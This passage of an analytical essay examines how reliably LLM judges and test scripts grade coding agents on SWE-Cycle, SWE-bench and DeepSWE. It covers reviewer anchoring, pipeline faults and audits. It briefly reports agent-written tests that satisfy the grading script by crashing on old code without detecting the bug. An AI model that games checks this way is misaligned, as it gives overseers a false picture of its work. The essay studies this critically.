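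Under the protocol, the reviewer first reads the issue, then the gold patch to establish what a correct solution looks like, then the agent's submission, and then the judge's scores and reasoning. The reviewer consults the logs and the model-written analysis only if this reading has not settled the case. Finally, the reviewer assigns the case to a category from a fixed list and records whether the judge, the script or neither was correct.

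This order matters because many disputes are about what happened when the code ran. For example, the script failed the Django patch with leftover merge conflict markers, while the judge gave it full marks. Before opening any log, a reviewer following the protocol would learn that the judge considered the patch functionally identical to the gold patch. If the reviewer found that convincing, the protocol would not require them to check the log. The categories are also one-sided, since the three main ones all describe faults of the script (it was too strict, it broke down or it was too lenient).

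Guan and colleagues don't make it entirely clear who the reviewers were. In one appendix, they describe three full-time professionals with computing-related degrees and more than two years of Python experience. In another, they describe two graduate researchers who labelled each disagreement independently. The two groups may have worked in separate rounds, but the paper gives only one set of verdicts and no figure for how often two reviewers agreed.

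The professionals completed about one case an hour, so the full set of 946 would have taken more than 900 hours. It consisted of the disagreements, some cases where the graders agreed, and 489 end-to-end submissions. A second researcher rechecked 48 cases blind and found one mistake. It is unclear whether only the first reviewer's label was hidden from this researcher or the judge's verdict was hidden too.

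### What they decided

| Task | Disagreements | Judge right | Script right | Neither | Agreements checked | Agreements confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 93 | 88 (94.6%) | 2 (2.2%) | 3 (3.2%) | 20 | 20 |
| Test writing | 173 | 173 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 28 | 27 |
| Environment setup | 105 | 105 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 38 | 37 |
| All | 371 | 366 (98.6%) | 2 (0.5%) | 3 (0.8%) | 86 | 84 |

Only the first row concerns grading patches. In those 93 cases, the reviewers found the judge wrong five times. If the cases are a random sample of such disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for the share in which reviewers side with the judge runs from about 88% to 98%. In the other 278 cases, the graders disagreed about whether an agent had set up an environment or written good tests, and the reviewers sided with the judge every time.

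In test writing, the two graders apply different standards. The script checks only that the new tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so an agent can satisfy it with a test that crashes on the old code for a reason unrelated to the bug. Under its rubric, the judge also assesses whether the test detects the bug and covers the main scenarios. Reviewers who care about test quality will therefore prefer the judge's score, even if the script has carried out its simpler check correctly.

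The last two columns, which do not appear in the study, come from subtracting the disagreements from the totals that Guan and colleagues give for each task. Guan and colleagues report that the reviewers confirmed 85 of the 86 agreements, or 97.8%, but 85 out of 86 is 98.8%. The task totals imply 84, or 97.7%, a difference of one case that hardly matters.

A more serious problem is that the judge's reported "alignment" with human judgment (95.6% for code, 99.5% for test writing and 99.3% for environment setup) comes mostly from cases where the judge and the script disagreed. The main text describes the 457 submissions as randomly selected, but 371 of them are the disagreements in the table. This unusual mix hardly affects the judge's figure, because the reviewers found the judge right about equally often whether or not the script agreed with it. The script was right on only about 19% of the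 457 submissions, but it would do far better on an ordinary mix, in which the two graders mostly agree.

### How often the graders disagree

The script's accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases depends on how common disagreements are. Guan and colleagues do not state this, but their numbers allow two estimates.

If the 86 agreements are a 10% random sample, as reported, there were about 860 agreements alongside the 371 disagreements. The two graders would then have disagreed on 371 of an estimated 1,231 submissions, or 30%. The same calculation for the code task alone gives 93 of 293, or 32%.

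The second estimate uses a table that sorts 3,267 disagreements by cause. Six models attempted three tasks for each of 489 issues, which makes 8,802 attempts. If the 3,267 disagreements come from these attempts, the disagreement rate is 37%.

The two estimates are fairly close, but the counts behind them are inconsistent. The 371 cases are a sample of the disagreements according to the main text, but all of them according to an appendix. With 3,267 disagreements among 8,802 attempts, there would be 5,535 agreements, and a tenth of those would be about 550, not 86. The two descriptions would both be true if the reviewers worked from a subset of about 1,231 attempts and examined every disagreement in it, but this is a guess.

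Taking the first estimate and the printed count of 85 confirmed agreements, the overall accuracy of each grader works out as follows.

| | Submissions | Judge right | Script right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 371 | 366 | 2 |
| Agreements (estimated) | 860 | 850 | 850 |
| Total | 1,231 | 1,216 (99%) | 852 (69%) |

This assumes that the 86 agreements are a random tenth, that the reviewers' verdicts are all correct, and that the graders were right as often on the unchecked agreements as on the checked ones. Using 84 confirmed agreements instead of 85 lowers both figures by about a point. Under the second estimate of the disagreement rate, the judge stays at 99% and the script drops to 62%.

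For code alone, the judge's estimated accuracy is 98% and the script's is 69%. These estimates depend heavily on the 20 agreements that the reviewers checked, all of which they confirmed. With a sample that small, both graders could still be wrong in up to about 14% of the cases where they agree. At that rate, accuracy on code would be 89% for the judge and 59% for the script.

### Part marks count as disagreements

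Much of the script's apparent error rate of three in ten, which would make it nearly useless for comparing agents, seems to come from how Guan and colleagues count disagreements. The script can only pass or fail a submission, while the judge can give anything from zero to four marks. In one of their examples of a script being too strict, the script failed a partial fix and the judge gave it one mark out of four. Both results mean the issue was unresolved, but Guan and colleagues count the case as a disagreement in which the judge was right.

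Such cases could be very common. In the comparison with and without the gold patch, the judge gave partial marks to 2,454 of the 5,771 attempts at the separate code and test-writing tasks, or 43%. None of these scores can match those of a script that gives only zero or full marks.

When the scores from the judge with the gold patch were converted to passes and failures, with half marks as the threshold, its false acceptance rate measured against the script was 8.7% and its false rejection rate was 0.3%. The two graders therefore disagree on at most 8.7% of submissions, whatever share of them the script passes. That is far below the 32% estimated above, so most of the code disagreements are probably about how many marks a patch deserves and would disappear if the judge could only pass or fail it. But this depends on the threshold. If only full marks counted as a pass, as in the benchmark's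 own solve rates, the graders would still disagree about a patch that the script passed and the judge gave three marks.

The script's 69% counts a missing part mark as an error, so it is not the share of the script's pass or fail verdicts that are right. Part marks help distinguish a near miss from an empty patch, but failing to give them is a different error from failing a patch that resolves the issue, and the reviewers' verdicts do not separate the two.

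In test writing, by contrast, the judge passed 35.2% of the submissions that the script had failed, with the pass mark again set at half marks and the gold patch available. Such frequent disagreement may be why test writing supplied nearly half of the 371 disagreements.

### The reviewers were not blind

The reviewers saw both graders' verdicts, with an argument for the judge's but only a log for the script's. They could also read an analysis by another language model, which may share some of the judge's mistakes. Several experiments suggest that people who review a model's output in this way tend to follow it.

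*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to SWE-Cycle's setting. The researchers planted defects in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers review them, in some cases starting from a review written by ChatGPT. The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised, many of which may have been real. But they also looked mostly at the places ChatGPT had pointed to, and they found no more of the serious defects than developers who worked without it. A reviewer in SWE-Cycle who has read the judge's reasoning may likewise check only the points it mentions and miss other problems.

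People are also bad at noticing when plausible code from a model is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were equally confident about both. Inaccurate explanations lowered accuracy compared with accurate ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no explanation.

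A model scores higher against labels that its own suggestions have influenced. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this by having crowdworkers label the themes in quotes from community conversations. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The task was subjective and the workers were not experts, so the effect should be smaller for trained reviewers who can see a gold patch, though the mechanism could be the same.

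A second reviewer does not remove the problem if both reviewers see the same material. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out that agreement between raters can overstate the quality of their labels when they have all seen the same suggestion. In their experiment, 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. Something similar may have happened in SWE-Cycle, where reviewers might have had to work through a long execution log if they doubted the judge, but not if they agreed with it.

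The end-to-end submissions provide some indirect evidence that the judge influenced the reviewers. Guan and colleagues had people score 489 of them on the judge's rubric, giving each six scores from 0 to 2. They describe the human scoring as independent, but 2,877 of the 2,903 scores (99.1%) were identical to the judge's. The match was 98.6% even on the static score for code, which depends on opinions about scope and completeness.

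Human raters rarely agree with each other that well. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (2025), raters were unanimous on 70.4% of 115 patches. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that three raters gave identical scores to between 30% and 64% of short code summaries, depending on the programming language and on what they were rating. These comparisons are a little unfair to SWE-Cycle, because agreement is easier on its three-level scale than on the five-level scale used for the code summaries, between two people than among three, and with a detailed rubric. But a gap this large is hard to explain unless the reviewers knew the judge's scores and changed them only when they saw a clear mistake.

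Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. A common shortcut is to run a third test only on the samples where the first two disagree. According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, this is usually not recommended because it biases the estimates. Errors that the first two tests share stay hidden, and if the third test tends to make the same errors as one of them, it will favor that test.

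In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test matched the new test in 64% of 86 conflicting results and the older one in 36%. The researchers declined to conclude from this which result was correct. Guan and colleagues did better in one respect by also checking some of the agreements. But their human reviewer had been shown the judge's reasoning, and so was not independent of one of the two graders being compared.

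A crude calculation suggests that the judge's lead on code would survive a good deal of bias. On code, the reviewers sided with the judge 88 times and with the script twice. For the two graders to be equally good on these disagreements, the script would have to be right, and the judge wrong, in 43 of those 88 cases. The reviewers would then have noticed only 5 of the judge's 48 errors, a far worse rate than that of the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, who noticed about half. If the reviewers also noticed about half, the judge made about 10 errors on code instead of 5, and was right in 89% of the disagreements. The calculation is crude because judging a one-line assertion, as those programmers did, is quite unlike reviewing a patch.

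The judge with that lead has the gold patch, can rerun the tests and can give partial credit. A judge that sees only the patch has none of these advantages, and when such judges disagreed with the tests, Li's blinded second model mostly agreed with the tests.

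## What kinds of cases split the judge from the script

With help from a language model, Guan and colleagues also sorted 3,267 disagreements between their judge and the test script by cause. They blamed 1,176 (36.0%) on a script that was too strict, 1,072 (32.8%) on a grading pipeline that broke down, 882 (27.0%) on a script that was too lenient, and 137 (4.2%) on something else. The published counts combine the three tasks, so it is unclear how many of the disagreements concern code patches.

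The study illustrates the categories with eleven examples. In most of them, the judge and the script would probably agree if the script followed SWE-bench's usual rules and both used the same pass mark.

### Alternative fixes that the script failed

Guan and colleagues give two examples of a script rejecting a correct patch because it differs from the gold patch. One comes from Teleport, a program that controls access to servers. The issue called for some configuration constants. The maintainers wrote the values directly into several files, whereas the agent defined them once as named constants and updated every reference. All 13 fail-to-pass tests passed and the judge gave the patch full marks, but the script gave it zero. Guan and colleagues attribute the zero to the agent having changed different files than the maintainers did.

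The other example comes from Valkey, an in-memory database. Again the judge gave full marks and the script gave zero, although every fail-to-pass test passed and no pass-to-pass test newly failed. Guan and colleagues say the tests were tied to how the gold patch works. That doesn't explain the zero, because an alternative fix rejected for that reason would have failed some of the tests.

SWE-bench's ordinary grading should not produce the Valkey result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) confirms that a patch only has to pass both sets of tests, and the grading code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* does not compare which files changed. The Teleport patch could have failed by breaking a pass-to-pass test, though Guan and colleagues don't mention that happening. But in that case the judge should have taken off a mark too.

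It is unclear why the two patches scored zero. SWE-bench's code has parsers for five Go projects but not for Teleport, so SWE-bench Pro's separate script, which may have different rules, probably graded that patch. The Valkey zero could be a pipeline fault. SWE-bench's current code discards a log that shows no failed tests if the test command reported an error, and it counts the patch as unresolved. Anyone reading such a log would see only passing tests next to a score of zero. Guan and colleagues don't describe their script in enough detail to tell whether this happened.

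Their description of the Valkey task also conflicts with the project's own records. They say the gold patch changes a table of commands to fix a permission check. The actual bug concerns a command called TOUCH. Valkey records when each key was last accessed, and a client can turn on a no-touch mode in which its commands leave that time unchanged. TOUCH is the exception, since its purpose is to update the time. The contributor gmbnomis reported in *TOUCH has no effect in scripts when client is in no-touch mode* that TOUCH did not update the time when a script called it. The server was checking the command the client had sent to start the script instead of the command the script was running.

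The merged fix, also by gmbnomis (2024), looks up the running command through a variable called `executing_client`. The agent's patch used the same variable, so the case does not show a test rejecting a different solution. The main difference is that the agent also checked whether the variable was empty. The merged fix lacked that check, which made the server crash in some circumstances, and the maintainers added it in August 2025. If Guan and colleagues describe the agent's patch correctly, it was safer than the merged fix and the judge was right to accept it.

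In a Django task from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), the issue asks for a template filter to be deprecated, and the test requires a warning in the maintainers' exact wording, which the issue never states. A patch that gives the same warning in different words does what the issue asks but fails the test. SWE-Cycle's judge would not count that patch as solved either, because its rubric gives such a patch at most half marks.

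### Part marks for partial fixes

Two other examples of "strictness" involve partial credit. In one, from the spreadsheet library PHPSpreadsheet, the agent added a method that removed the immediate error but left out changes the gold patch makes for references across worksheets. The judge gave one mark out of four and the script gave zero, so neither grader counted the issue as solved.

Test scripts can also record partial success. SWE-bench's code gives a "partial" status to a patch that passes some of the fail-to-pass tests and all the pass-to-pass tests, but still counts it as unresolved. The status cannot apply when a task has only one fail-to-pass test, as the median SWE-bench task does. In those tasks, a judge's partial credit provides information that the tests can't.

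An example from the web browser qutebrowser is harder to classify. The agent's patch handled the main kinds of file path but missed some minor edge cases. The judge gave it three marks out of four, and the script gave it zero. The rubric allows a code patch three marks only if it passes every fail-to-pass test. If the judge deducted the fourth mark for the missing edge cases, the patch must also have passed every pass-to-pass test, and an ordinary script would have accepted it. If the judge deducted it because the patch broke an existing test, the script was right to fail the patch.

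### Pipelines that broke down

Guan and colleagues say that about a third of the disagreements involved a problem with running the tests or reading their results. Several of these cases come from Apache Lucene, a Java search library, where the agent had to set up the environment. The agent installed the right version of Java and the build tools, and the judge found from the test program's XML report that all 108 tests passed. Guan and colleagues explain that the script gave a score of zero because its parser was written for the output format of Maven, and Lucene uses a different build tool, Gradle.

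SWE-bench's current code has a Gradle parser for Lucene, but it relies on an earlier installation step that changes Gradle's settings. In an environment task, the agent starts without the prepared environment, so that step may never have run. If it hasn't, the parser would find no results.

A similar fault affected Gson, Google's library for the JSON data format. The script ran the tests through Maven Daemon, a version of Maven that stays running in the background, and the daemon timed out while starting up. All 10 tests passed with ordinary Maven.

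In both examples the tests gave the correct result, but the pipeline lost it. This is a good reason to have a person or model read the log before recording a zero. The judge relied on the same tests to reach its verdict, so these examples are not evidence that a judge is better than tests.

The failures in Node.js projects are different because the judge had no test results either. In about 178 cases, a file that the package manager needs was missing or corrupted after installation, and every later command failed. The judge gave credit from reading the submission alone, so neither grade shows whether the work functioned. If these were environment tasks, installing the packages was also part of the agent's job, so the agent may have caused some of the broken installations.

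The 178 cases probably come from very few issues. The benchmark's language percentages imply that about 18 issues are in JavaScript or TypeScript. Six models each attempted three tasks per issue, for a total of about 324 attempts. If all 178 failures are among those attempts, the same fault affected more than half of the attempts.

Even if every attempt at a Java, JavaScript or TypeScript issue had broken the pipeline, that would explain only about 430 of the 1,072 cases, and Java adds only about six issues. The other 640 or so cases must come mainly from Python and Go, which make up 87% of the benchmark. Guan and colleagues give no example of a breakdown in either language.

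Parsers sometimes misread Python logs. In the Django task django-13710, one test's log entry runs over two lines. *UTBoost* (2025) found that the original SWE-bench parser took the test's description, "Regression for #9362", for its name. This does no harm if the parser makes the same mistake every time, but if the log's layout changes, the script may not find the test and so count it as failed. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reran the tests on a sample of Django patches to confirm their labels and replaced four patches as a result. Three of those replacements were mistakes caused by a parser error.

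*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) reports that when Java tests run at the same time, their output can become so mixed up that no fixed set of rules can parse it. Java and C tests can also give different results between runs when too many threads are active. In C and C++ projects, compiled files that an agent leaves behind can prevent its patch from being applied.

Pipeline faults can also let a bad patch pass. For six JavaScript projects, SWE-bench's script counts a test as passed unless the log shows that it failed, so a patch would pass if the test program never started. The developers have since added a check that the tests ran. They also compare the log with the test command's exit status, because a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines. Newer code flags likely infrastructure faults, such as running out of memory or losing the network connection. The flag does not change the score, so an issue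 still counts as unresolved if the agent's environment crashed.

### Work that passed but lost marks

Three of the four examples of a script being too lenient concern tests that an agent wrote. In one, for Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, the tests import a function that exists only after the fix. The import crashes on the old code and the tests pass on the new code, which satisfies the script. The judge objected that the crash would occur whether or not the tests could detect the bug.

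The objection is fair, but some maintainers' tests have the same weakness. *Multi-SWE-bench* notes that in some repositories the new tests cannot compile or run on the old code because they refer to functions or variables that the fix introduces.

For coreutils, a set of standard command-line tools, the agent tested unusual filenames with one type of checksum but not with a second type that the maintainers' tests cover. The judge gave one mark out of four. Incomplete coverage is a reasonable criticism, but the score seems too low. Under the rubric, the work appears to earn at least two marks: one for design, because it tests a single scenario, and at least one for execution, because the test fails before the fix and passes after it.

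The agent's test for Vuls, a program that scans for security vulnerabilities, covered a function that the fix had not changed. The test passed both before and after the fix, so it could not detect the bug, and the judge was right to give it one mark. A script that requires a test to fail on the old code should also have rejected it, but Guan and colleagues report that the script gave it full marks.

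### A Django regression in detail

The remaining example, django-13590, is a code patch. In Django, a program can ask the database for values within a range by passing a pair such as (1, 5). Gordon Wrigley reported on Django's bug tracker that the query crashed if the pair was a named tuple, a tuple whose entries also have names.

Django processes each value in the pair and then builds a new pair of the same type. It was passing all the values to the type's constructor as a single argument. An ordinary tuple accepts that, but a named tuple expects one argument for each field. Wrigley suggested unpacking the values into separate arguments. The agent's patch did this for every type, which fixed named tuples and broke ordinary ones.

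| How Django rebuilds the pair | Ordinary tuple | Named tuple |
|---|---|---|
| One argument containing all the values (original code) | Works | Crashes |
| A separate argument for each value (agent's patch) | Crashes | Works |
| Separate arguments only if the type has a `_make` method (gold patch) | Works | Works |

The gold patch identifies named tuples by their `_make` method, which ordinary lists and tuples lack. The discussion under Wrigley's report suggests that a regression was easy to introduce. Mariusz Felisiak, a Django maintainer, initially objected that the first patch proposed by a person broke an earlier fix.

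In one case, the agent's patch passed the fail-to-pass test but failed five pass-to-pass tests. The judge ran the full test suite, found the regression and gave the patch one mark out of four. The script gave it full marks because, according to Guan and colleagues, the script checked only the target tests.

The judge was right about this patch, and SWE-bench's own script would have given the same verdict, since Guan and colleagues describe the five failures as pass-to-pass tests. Their script may not have counted such tests, but that would not explain the score of zero in the Valkey case, where no test failed. Either their scripts differ from SWE-bench's rules in more than one way, or some of the case descriptions are wrong.

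### How the pass mark changes the count

Guan and colleagues do not say what they counted as a disagreement when they sorted the 3,267 cases. The choice of pass mark strongly affects the "too lenient" category.

When half marks counted as a pass, the judge rejected at most 0.3% of the code patches and agent-written tests that the script had passed. That amounts to fewer than 20 of the 5,771 attempts at these two tasks. If the 882 "too lenient" cases came from the same tasks, as all four examples do, then in nearly all of them the judge lowered the score but still passed the attempt. Some may have come from environment setup, for which Guan and colleagues report no such rates.

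In the published Django, coreutils and Vuls examples, the judge gave only one mark to work that the script had passed. If the error rates are correct, such cases must be rare.

If a pass requires full marks, there are more disagreements, because three marks from the judge then conflict with a pass from the script. The judge gave three marks to 1,033 of the 5,771 attempts, which is more than the number in the "too lenient" category. But the missing mark may be unrelated to whether the patch works.

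A pass mark of half marks can also lead the judge to accept tests that the script rejects. Under the rubric for test writing, a well-designed test that fails even on the fixed code can get three marks, two for design and one for execution. A test that passes on the buggy code, and so cannot detect the bug, can still get two. This may partly explain why the judge accepted 35.2% of the agent-written tests that the script had rejected. If a pass required full marks, a judge that followed the rubric would reject both kinds of test.

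The judge accepts few failing code patches when the pass mark is half the maximum score. Its false acceptance rate is 8.7%, so it would wrongly accept at most about 255 of the 2,934 patches that the six models wrote.

### Which disagreements would remain

The table below shows what would happen to the eleven examples if the pipeline worked, the script applied its stated rules, and the judge passed only work with full marks.

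| Example | Task | Judge's marks | Script in the study | Repaired script | Still a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valkey | Code | 4 of 4 | Fail | Pass | No |
| Teleport | Code | 4 of 4 | Fail | Pass, if no existing test broke | Probably not |
| PHPSpreadsheet | Code | 1 of 4 | Fail | Fail | No |
| qutebrowser | Code | 3 of 4 | Fail | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lucene | Environment | Not stated | Fail | Pass | Probably not |
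| Gson | Environment | 4 of 4 | Fail | Pass | No |
| Node.js projects | Not stated | Not stated | Fail | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ansible | Test writing | Not stated | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| django-13590 | Code | 1 of 4 | Pass | Fail | No |
| coreutils | Test writing | 1 of 4 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Vuls | Test writing | 1 of 4 | Pass | Fail | No |

The two clear disagreements that remain are both about test writing, not whether a code patch works. In both, the judge assesses the quality of the tests and the script does not.

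Repairing the pipeline would remove the "breakdown" category from the 3,267 cases, although real test results might then support either grader in cases like the Node.js ones. Giving both graders the same pass mark would remove partial fixes from the "too strict" category. SWE-Cycle's judge can't count correct patches as solved if they fail overspecified tests, so those patches would not remain in dispute either. Guan and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,176 cases are partial fixes, so the number of disputes that would remain is unknown.

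Part of the "too lenient" category would remain after both changes, because even a script that works perfectly checks only what its tests cover. *More Effort or a Different Model?* rechecked 30 Django patches that had passed both the original tests and a stronger set, and found that three were wrong. Each mishandled some input that the official fix handles and that no test uses. A judge that reads the code might notice such an error, but a better parser would not help.

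## Disagreements settled by another model or by a new test

The reviewers in Guan and colleagues' study read the judge's reasoning before ruling on a disagreement, which may have made them side with the judge too readily. Other researchers have used a second language model as the reviewer because it is cheap to run on hundreds of patches and easy to keep blind. The strictest of these studies also requires a short program that shows the disputed patch behaving incorrectly.

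### A reviewer that sees neither verdict

Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of the SWE-bench Verified patches that three patch-only judges had graded. Li gave it the issue, the agent's patch, the gold patch and the maintainers' tests, but not the test result or any judge's verdict.

For each of the 35 agents, Li sampled up to five patches that failed the tests but that at least two of the three judges accepted, and up to five that passed but that at least two judges rejected. For comparison, Li also sampled up to two failing and up to two passing patches per agent on which all three judges agreed with the tests.

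| Patches | Reviewed | GPT-5.5 disputes the test result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted failures | 175 | 41 (23.4%) | 17.8–30.2% |
| Rejected passes | 175 | 86 (49.1%) | 41.8–56.5% |
| Failures that all three judges rejected | 69 | 2 (2.9%) | |
| Passes that all three judges accepted | 70 | 2 (2.9%) | |

GPT-5.5 agreed with the tests about three times in four when the judges had accepted a failing patch, but only half the time when they had rejected a passing one.

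GPT-5.5 may have been wrong about some of the 41 accepted failures it considered correct. It marked the tests as overspecified in 18 of them. It found nothing wrong with the tests in the other 23, but a correct patch should pass fair tests, so GPT-5.5 probably misread some of these patches. Others may have broken a pass-to-pass test, which GPT-5.5 could have missed because the prompt names only the fail-to-pass tests, and a few may have failed because of a pipeline fault. If GPT-5.5 was wrong about all 23, the judges were right about only 18 of the 175 accepted failures, or 10%.

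The 86 passing patches that GPT-5.5 rejected are harder to check, because no failed test shows where the supposed mistake is. GPT-5.5 had the gold patch, so it might have noticed a case that the agent missed and the tests don't cover, or it might have mistaken a harmless difference from the gold patch for a bug. Li warns that a model's criticism of a passing patch can't replace stronger tests or an engineer's review.

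GPT-5.5 disputed only 2 of the 70 passes that all three judges had accepted, so it was not harsh on everything. But two of the three judges, like GPT-5.5, come from OpenAI, so every majority in the sample includes at least one OpenAI model. If these models tend to misread the same patches, GPT-5.5 would confirm the judges' mistakes even without seeing their verdicts. Li has prepared a blind review of 489 patches by two people, which would help settle this, but neither reviewer has supplied any labels yet.

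### What these rates would mean for one agent

Take the earlier example of an agent with a resolve rate of 60%, graded by GPT-6 Sol with its median error rates. Out of 100 patches, there are 16 accepted failures and 13 rejected passes. If GPT-5.5 would dispute the test result as often here as in Li's sample, the number of disagreements that the judge wins is

$$16 \times 0.234 + 13 \times 0.491 \approx 10.1$$

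GPT-5.5 would side with the judge in about a third of the 29 disagreements. It would also dispute the shared verdict on about two of the 71 patches where the judge and the tests agree. By GPT-5.5's standard, the tests grade about 88 of the 100 patches correctly and the judge about 79.

This is only an illustration, because Li's sample contains equal numbers of accepted failures and rejected passes, while the mix in real disagreements depends on the judge and the agent. At its median error rates, Gemini 3.5 Flash would produce about 26 accepted failures and 6 rejected passes for the same agent, and its share of wins would drop to 28%. The sample also includes about the same number of patches from each agent, regardless of how many disagreements that agent had.

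A third is probably too high a share of the disagreements to credit to GPT-6 Sol. Li sampled disagreements in which at least two judges opposed the tests, so GPT-5.5 never reviewed the patches on which GPT-6 Sol alone disagreed with the tests. The dispute rate for those patches is unknown but probably lower, since it falls to 2.9% when all three judges side with the tests.

Li estimated how the judges' error rates would change if GPT-5.5's verdicts were taken into account, interpolating for the unsampled cases. The average false acceptance rate fell from 58.9% to 56.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 60.6% to 56.6% for GPT-5 mini and from 36.7% to 34.3% for GPT-6 Sol. Faulty test results therefore seem to explain only a small part of the judges' leniency. They also don't seem to explain why the judges are more lenient with stronger agents, because among the accepted failures, GPT-5.5 disputed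 the test result about as often for strong agents as for weak ones (a rank correlation of −0.003).

### An audit that takes the judge as its reference

Datacurve, the company behind the coding benchmark DeepSWE, used a judge to measure test scripts' errors. DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch, and a hand-written program grades solutions to each task by checking their observable behaviour rather than looking for a particular implementation.

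For the audit, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from DeepSWE and 30 from SWE-bench Pro. Ten model configurations attempted them, with three rollouts, and a language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. The judge reportedly read the agent's trajectory, the reference solution and the test result. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (May 2026) gives the error rates of the two benchmarks' test scripts, measured against the judge's verdicts.

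| Benchmark | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

It is unclear what these are percentages of. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's graders "rejected correct solutions 24 percent of the time", which suggests that the 24% is a share of the correct patches. The judge and the tests would then disagree on between 8.5% and 24% of all patches, depending on how many are correct. If the rates were shares of all attempts instead, the two would disagree on 32.5%.

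The arithmetic slightly favours the first reading. Ten configurations each attempted 30 tasks three times, which makes 900 attempts per benchmark, and no whole number of attempts out of 900 rounds to 8.5%. But the rate could still be a share of all attempts if Datacurve left a few out.

The audit counts every disagreement as an error by the tests, so it doesn't determine which grader is right. Even a poor judge will find errors this way. In the example of 100 patches above, GPT-6 Sol accepts 63 patches, 16 of which fail the tests. If GPT-6 Sol's verdicts were treated as correct, the tests would have a false rejection rate of 25%, about the same as Datacurve's figure for SWE-bench Pro. But GPT-5.5 would reject about 12 of those 16 patches, as the tests did.

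If the audit's judge often misread patches, it should have disagreed with DeepSWE's graders too, but it hardly ever did. The difference between the benchmarks therefore probably comes from a difference in their tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

But other explanations are possible. DeepSWE's tasks may be easier to judge, for example if their instructions describe the required behaviour more fully. A judge that is given the test result may also agree with it unless there is a clear reason not to. Datacurve was also comparing its own benchmark with a competing one, which may have biased the comparison.

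### Outside checks on DeepSWE

Two later checks found faults in DeepSWE without a judge. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, applied each task's reference solution and ran the grader on it. At first, all 113 tasks failed because a Docker plugin was missing from Kim's machine. With the plugin installed, four still failed, and again when Kim reran them one at a time. The cause could be a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software environment since Datacurve built it.

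A random sample of 30 tasks would include at least one of those four about 71% of the time. If the grader rejects every solution to such a task, each correct solution would count as a false rejection. Datacurve's 1.1% allows for few such rejections, so perhaps its sample missed all four tasks, the agents wrote few correct patches for any it included, or the failures do not occur on Datacurve's own machines.

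In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also found four tasks whose reference solution did not get full marks, and three more whose reference solution got different results between runs. For the other 106 tasks, they deleted one hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines) at a time from the reference solution and graded what was left. On 36 of these tasks, at least one of the cut-down patches still got full marks.

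This result isn't directly comparable with Datacurve's false acceptance rate of 0.3%. The 36 tasks are those on which at least one artificial patch passed, whereas Datacurve's rate is for patches that agents wrote. That rate may be much lower because agents seldom leave out exactly the part that the tests don't cover.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues count every cut-down patch as incomplete, but a missing hunk does not always matter. When they deleted single lines instead, the tests gave full marks to an altered patch on 50 tasks, and on at least 18 of these the deleted line was only a comment or documentation. On Terminal-Bench, they concluded that 34 of the 44 damaged solutions that the tests accepted still met every requirement. The tests for some of the 36 DeepSWE tasks may therefore be sound. They still describe DeepSWE's graders as the strongest official ones they examined.

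Datacurve has changed its grading since the audit, so the audit's four rates describe the earlier version. In *DeepSWE v1.1*, the grader applies the agent's committed changes in a fresh container, and the agent can no longer access the project's later history.

### The gold patch as a control on the judge

A judge that accepts a patch that fails the tests may have used bad criteria. One way to check is to have it grade the gold patch, a fix known to be correct, by the same criteria. If the gold patch gets a low score, the judge's high score for the failing patch is little evidence that the failing patch is correct.

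Faros AI, a company that sells software for grading agents without running their code, used this control on its own judge. The judge, described in *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* (July 2026), scores each patch from 0 to 1 on a checklist written for the task. The company tried it on 509 patches for roughly 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and 152 of the patches failed the tests but scored above the average for passing patches.

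Another language model then sorted the 152 cases by cause. It received the agent's patch, the gold patch, the task, the checklist with the judge's verdict on each item, the gold patch's score and the test results. If the gold patch also scored poorly, the case counted as a fault of the checklist.

| Cause | Share of the 152 | Grader that Faros AI favours | Grader that is right if the patch must fully work |
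|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss, such as a correct fix with a broken import | 47% | Judge | Tests |
| Valid alternative design | 23% | Judge | Judge |
| Correct change that breaks existing tests | 7% | Judge, with reservations | Tests |
| Mechanical breakage, such as broken imports or junk files | 12% | Tests | Tests |
| Incomplete or placeholder code | 9% | Tests | Tests |
| Faulty checklist | 1% | Tests | Unclear |

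Faros AI concludes that the judge's score worked as intended in about three quarters of the cases and that the judge was mistaken in about a fifth. But the three quarters include near misses and patches that broke existing tests. These may deserve partial credit, though none would work if merged as submitted. If the question is whether the patch resolves the issue without breaking anything, the tests were right in about three quarters of the cases, and the judge was right in the 23% that were valid alternative designs.

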